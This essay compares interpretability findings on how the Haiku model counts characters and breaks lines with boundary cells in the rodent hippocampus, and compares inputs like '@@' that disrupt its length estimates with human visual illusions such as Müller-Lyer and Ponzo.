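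### Sensing a wall and inferring a limit

A rat can see or touch a wall, but Haiku has to infer the end of a line and needs a couple of earlier lines to do so reliably. Boundary vector cells don't need earlier examples. Lever describes cells that responded to walls and drops the first time rats entered a new environment. In one test, the rats explored two platforms placed either side by side or 13 cm apart. The gap created a drop, and the cells gained a new firing field beside it.

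Border cells also depend on sensory input. *Visual landmarks sharpen grid cell metric and confer context specificity* reports recordings of 63 border cells in mice, whose firing became less concentrated at the edge of the arena in darkness. But some cells in the subiculum, which Lever and colleagues call vector trace cells, also keep a memory of boundaries and can continue firing after a barrier has gone. Because of this memory, they are the most similar of these cells to Haiku, which also applies a remembered length to a line that has not ended yet.

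The ablations in Haiku show what the model uses its count for. Inserting a barrier in the animal experiments shows only what makes a boundary cell fire, not what the rat uses the cell for.

### Which comes first, position or boundary

In the boundary vector cell model, boundary signals help produce place fields. For example, an input tuned to a wall 10 cm to the north and another tuned to a wall 30 cm to the east would together produce a field around the spot where both are strong. Haiku does the reverse and uses the position in the line to produce the boundary signal.

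In the brain, the order of boundary cells and place cells is less certain than the model suggests. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* points out that the subiculum receives input from the hippocampal regions that contain place cells, so its boundary cells may derive from place cells. In its account, the subiculum predicts where the animal will go over roughly the next 20 seconds. Because rats often run along walls, these predictions link places along the same wall, which produces a long firing field beside the wall. The paper suggests that the boundary vector cell model may describe entorhinal border cells better than it describes cells in the subiculum.

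If this is right, the subiculum and Haiku both represent position before boundaries, but they would calculate boundaries differently. The subiculum's boundary responses would come from habits of movement, while Haiku's come from comparing a count with a stored width.

### Countdowns in other kinds of text

Similar heads also appear in tasks unrelated to page width. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger open model, to write sentences with a given number of words and a given final word. Three heads in one layer read the requested length from the prompt. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third at the end. Their combined output was strongest just before the sentence reached the target length, so the researchers called them countdown heads.

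The heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length, each followed by a closing mark, and then a third string. They replaced the activity at the first two closing marks with activity from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing marks therefore store a length, much as newlines do in Haiku. Also as in Haiku, lengths and current positions lie on two similar curves, which the heads line up, and the similarities show ringing.

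To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on a large collection of text. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses. The examples show that the countdown signal is present in many kinds of text, but not that the model depends on it in each one.

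These tasks measure length in words, characters or tokens, and a ten-word sentence can take up different amounts of room on a page. Each task involves comparing progress so far with an expected total. This makes a wall a less apt comparison, since a wall stops a rat whether or not the rat has any expectation of how far it can go. There could still be a parallel with the hippocampus, whose cells also represent some non-spatial variables.

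## Inputs that make the model misjudge line length, compared with visual illusions

The experiments described so far changed Haiku's count by editing its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted line breaking by changing only the text. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same. The newline was still the correct next token, but Haiku became substantially less likely to predict it.

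### How the researchers chose "@@"

Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads on a wider range of text to find out what else these heads do. Some of them normally attend from each newline to the previous one, but in git diffs they sometimes attended to "@@" instead. A git diff lists the changes between two versions of a file, and "@@" marks the line numbers at the start of each block of changes. Code from the file can follow on the same line. Because the marker and the numbers are not part of that code, it could make sense to start counting after them.

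As the researchers predicted, "@@" distracted the same heads in ordinary prose. In the altered aluminum prompt, the heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous newline.

The mistake may be partly because some counting heads are in the first layer. A first-layer head receives only the vectors for individual tokens, so it has no information about whether a "@@" is in a git diff or a passage about metals. If such a head attends to "@@" because doing so is useful in git diffs, it will also attend to it in prose.

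It is less clear how the distraction changes the model's decision. If "@@" made the current line seem shorter, "aluminum" would seem to fit and Haiku would be less likely to break the line. If it made an earlier line seem shorter, Haiku would estimate a narrower line width and be more likely to break. The newline's probability drops, which fits the first explanation, but heads that attend from one newline to another seem better suited to measuring finished lines. Reading the character count and line width from the model's activations after the insertion could settle this, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report doing so.

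### Testing 180 other strings

To test whether any nonsensical string would disturb the model, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions in the aluminum prompt. Half repeated a single character, such as "@@". Most strings moderately changed the newline's probability from its original 0.79 but left the newline as the most likely next token. The effects of repeated characters and mixed pairs did not clearly differ.

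Seven strings were much more disruptive: "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of them seem to be related to code or to act as delimiters, which are characters that separate one piece of text from another. Two contain the vertical bar, which separates cells in some text tables. Gurnee and colleagues note elsewhere that the boundary heads' method also works when vertical bars, rather than newlines, separate the text. Haiku may therefore tend to measure from delimiters in general, including "@@".

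Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the newline prediction more. This supports the researchers' explanation, but code-like strings might have other effects, such as changing what kind of text the model expects next. A stronger test would leave "@@" in the prompt and restore the heads' original attention. If the prediction recovered, the shift in attention would be the cause. The researchers report only the correlation, and they measured it on a single prompt.

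### Asking the model to compare lengths

In the aluminum prompt, Haiku has to estimate length to predict the next token, but it isn't asked about length directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also asked it, in a multiple-choice question, which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed its answer, and the effect remained when they swapped the order of the choices, so a preference for the first or second option can't explain it.

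The result depended on how much text followed the "@@". When that text was longer than the other choice, Haiku picked the other choice as the shorter one. We would expect this if the model measured from the "@@" instead of from the start of the line.

For example, suppose one line has 40 characters and the other has 30 (invented numbers). If "@@" comes after the first 15 characters of the longer line, 23 characters follow it. A model that counted only those 23 would wrongly judge the 40-character line to be shorter. If "@@" comes after the first 5 characters, 33 follow it, and the same model would correctly choose the 30-character line. A general tendency to underestimate any line containing "@@" could also produce the first answer, but it would explain less naturally why the answer depends on how many characters follow "@@".

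### Length illusions in people

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with several illusions of length, including the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions. In the first, which Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, two lines have the same length, but the one ending in fins that open outwards looks longer than the one ending in arrowheads. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie one above the other between two sloping lines that converge towards the top, like railway tracks running into the distance. The upper line looks longer.

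The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in the 1960s that both illusions come from a normally useful adjustment for distance. A person walking away does not seem to shrink, even though their image on the retina does, because the visual system takes the distance into account. In a flat drawing, cues such as converging lines can trigger the same adjustment when there is no real difference in distance. On this account, the visual system enlarges the upper Ponzo line because it treats that line as farther away. It likewise enlarges the line with outward-opening fins, which resembles the far corner of a room, relative to the line with arrowheads, which resembles the near corner of a building.

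Gregory's account resembles Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that Haiku misapplies a habit. Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image-source relationships*, offer a more general version. They used a database of natural scenes that recorded the distance to each point to estimate how likely different physical objects were to have produced a given pattern on the retina. These probabilities correctly predicted the Müller-Lyer illusion and its main variants. They conclude that vision relies on such probabilities because many different objects could have produced the same image on the retina.

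Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, list several other explanations for the Müller-Lyer illusion that don't involve expectations about the world. People may average the length of the line with the length of the whole figure, fins included. They may confuse the ends of the line with the tips of the fins. Early visual processing may blur fine detail, shifting the apparent ends of the line, or the fins may cause the eyes to overshoot. Amir and Firestone write that the field has no complete account and several mechanisms may contribute.

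The cause of the Ponzo illusion is also disputed. Fisher used a background that people could see either as a corridor, with the narrow end far away, or as a pyramid, with the narrow end close. The illusion was about equally strong either way, which is hard to explain by perceived distance. Gregory replied that the adjustment for distance is automatic and does not depend on how people consciously interpret the drawing. Prinzmetal and Beck found that tilting people's bodies by 30 degrees strengthened the plain Ponzo illusion but not a version set in a realistic corridor, so the two versions may have different causes.

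An artificial network can also show the Müller-Lyer illusion. In *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition* (2013), Zeman, Obst and colleagues trained HMAX, a model of how the brain recognises objects, to sort lines into short and long with over 90% accuracy, then tested it on Müller-Lyer figures. According to the follow-up paper *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, HMAX made the same kind of error as people, and in both the error grew as the angle of the fins became sharper. HMAX has no eye movements, so the illusion does not require them. HMAX's errors are also a closer match to the human illusion than anything in Haiku, because the same figures produce the same pattern of errors in HMAX and in people.

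### Whether people learn the illusions

The comparison with Haiku depends on visual illusions also coming from learned expectations. Haiku must have learned how to treat "@@" in training, but people may not need experience to see the Müller-Lyer illusion.

The best-known evidence that the Müller-Lyer illusion is learned came from Marshall Segall and his colleagues, who tested people in more than a dozen societies in the 1960s. Students in Evanston, Illinois, experienced the illusion strongly, while some groups, including San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, experienced it weakly or not at all. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see the fins as corners.

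Amir and Firestone argue that this is almost certainly wrong. The illusion appears in other animals, works with curved lines or no lines at all, and occurs in touch. They also find the cross-cultural data inconsistent. In 1905, for example, W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest-dwelling groups in India, the Urális and the Sholagas, experienced the illusion more strongly than English people did. Amir and Firestone also criticise the research practices behind the original findings. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, these included discarding inconvenient data.

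Children who gain sight late provide a more direct test. Tapan Gandhi and colleagues studied children aged 8 to 16 who had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes and could see little more than hands moving close to their faces. Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind* reports that 48 hours after surgery, both the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions affected them, as they did sighted children of similar age and background. It would be hard to learn what room corners look like in two days, so a long period of visual learning is an unlikely cause. The study does not rule out every contribution from experience, because the children had seen some light and movement before surgery.

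Experience can still change how strong the illusion is. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* found a stronger illusion in children born with impaired vision than in children with healthy sight. The illusion was weaker in older children and in those who had used low-vision aids. These associations are the opposite of what we would expect if the illusion came from a habit built up by seeing, because more and better visual experience should then strengthen it.

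The evidence for learning is better for other illusions. Leibowitz and colleagues found that students in Pennsylvania experienced a stronger Ponzo illusion than students in Guam when the background was a photograph of a field or a railway, though the two groups differed little when shown plain converging lines. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, which disputes Amir and Firestone's broader conclusion, compared people in British and American cities, a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages. It reports large differences on several illusions, including the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines appear to slope. Culture may therefore affect some illusions even if it does not cause the Müller-Lyer illusion.

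This weakens the claim that both Haiku and people misapply learned expectations. Gurnee and colleagues could drop the requirement that the individual learned the expectation. Howe and Purves say that the probabilistic strategy behind the Müller-Lyer illusion "has evolved", and evolution, like training, can fit a system to its usual conditions. But the comparison would still fail if the illusion comes from blurring or averaging rather than from an expectation about the world.

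### Measuring from the wrong place

The multiple-choice results suggest that Haiku may measure the wrong stretch of text, the part after "@@", fairly accurately. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, people usually know which line to judge, but it looks longer or shorter than it is.

One explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that people confuse the ends of the line with the tips of the fins. If people partly measure from tip to tip, they are measuring the wrong stretch, as the model does. But the Müller-Lyer error is partial and depends on the angle of the fins, whereas a complete restart at "@@" would remove everything before it from the count, so moving "@@" five characters to the right would make the line seem exactly five characters shorter. The heads in the aluminum prompt attended to both the newline and the "@@", however, so the real effect could be a blend of two starting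 points. To test this, researchers would need to move "@@" along a line and measure the size of the error. Gurnee and colleagues report which choice the model picked, not how far off its estimate was.

Unusually short tokens might produce a closer parallel to the Müller-Lyer illusion. If Haiku corrects too little for token length when counting characters, it should overestimate the length of a line made of such tokens, even though the line's start and end have not moved. "When Models Manipulate Manifolds" does not report a test for this error.

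### An ambiguous delimiter or an adversarial input

Perhaps Haiku is not making a mistake. In a git diff, it can be right to measure the code on that line starting from the "@@". If a prompt left it unclear whether "@@" was part of the text or a marker between two pieces of it, counting only what follows would be reasonable. This explanation is more plausible for the multiple-choice question, where the answer depends on what counts as the text, than for the aluminum prompt. In the aluminum prompt, the surrounding lines are ordinary prose, no line numbers follow the "@@", and the characters take up space like any others.

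One way to distinguish a misreading from an illusion would be to tell Haiku that "@@" is part of the line, which Gurnee and colleagues do not report doing. If this fixed the answer, the original error would look more like a misunderstanding of the prompt. If the error remained, the comparison with human illusions would be stronger, because, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor emphasised, the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even in people who have measured the lines and know that they are equal. There is some reason to expect the heads to keep attending to "@@", at least in the first layer, where a head cannot use the meaning of an earlier sentence. Later layers could still correct the answer.

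"@@" also resembles an adversarial input, a small change chosen to make a model go wrong. Researchers often find such inputs by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work, which is how Gurnee and colleagues found the other six disruptive strings. For "@@", they first saw what the counting heads did in git diffs and predicted that the same characters would disrupt those heads in prose. They then confirmed both the disruption and the change in the model's output. This is good evidence that they understood part of the mechanism, whether or not the error counts as an illusion.
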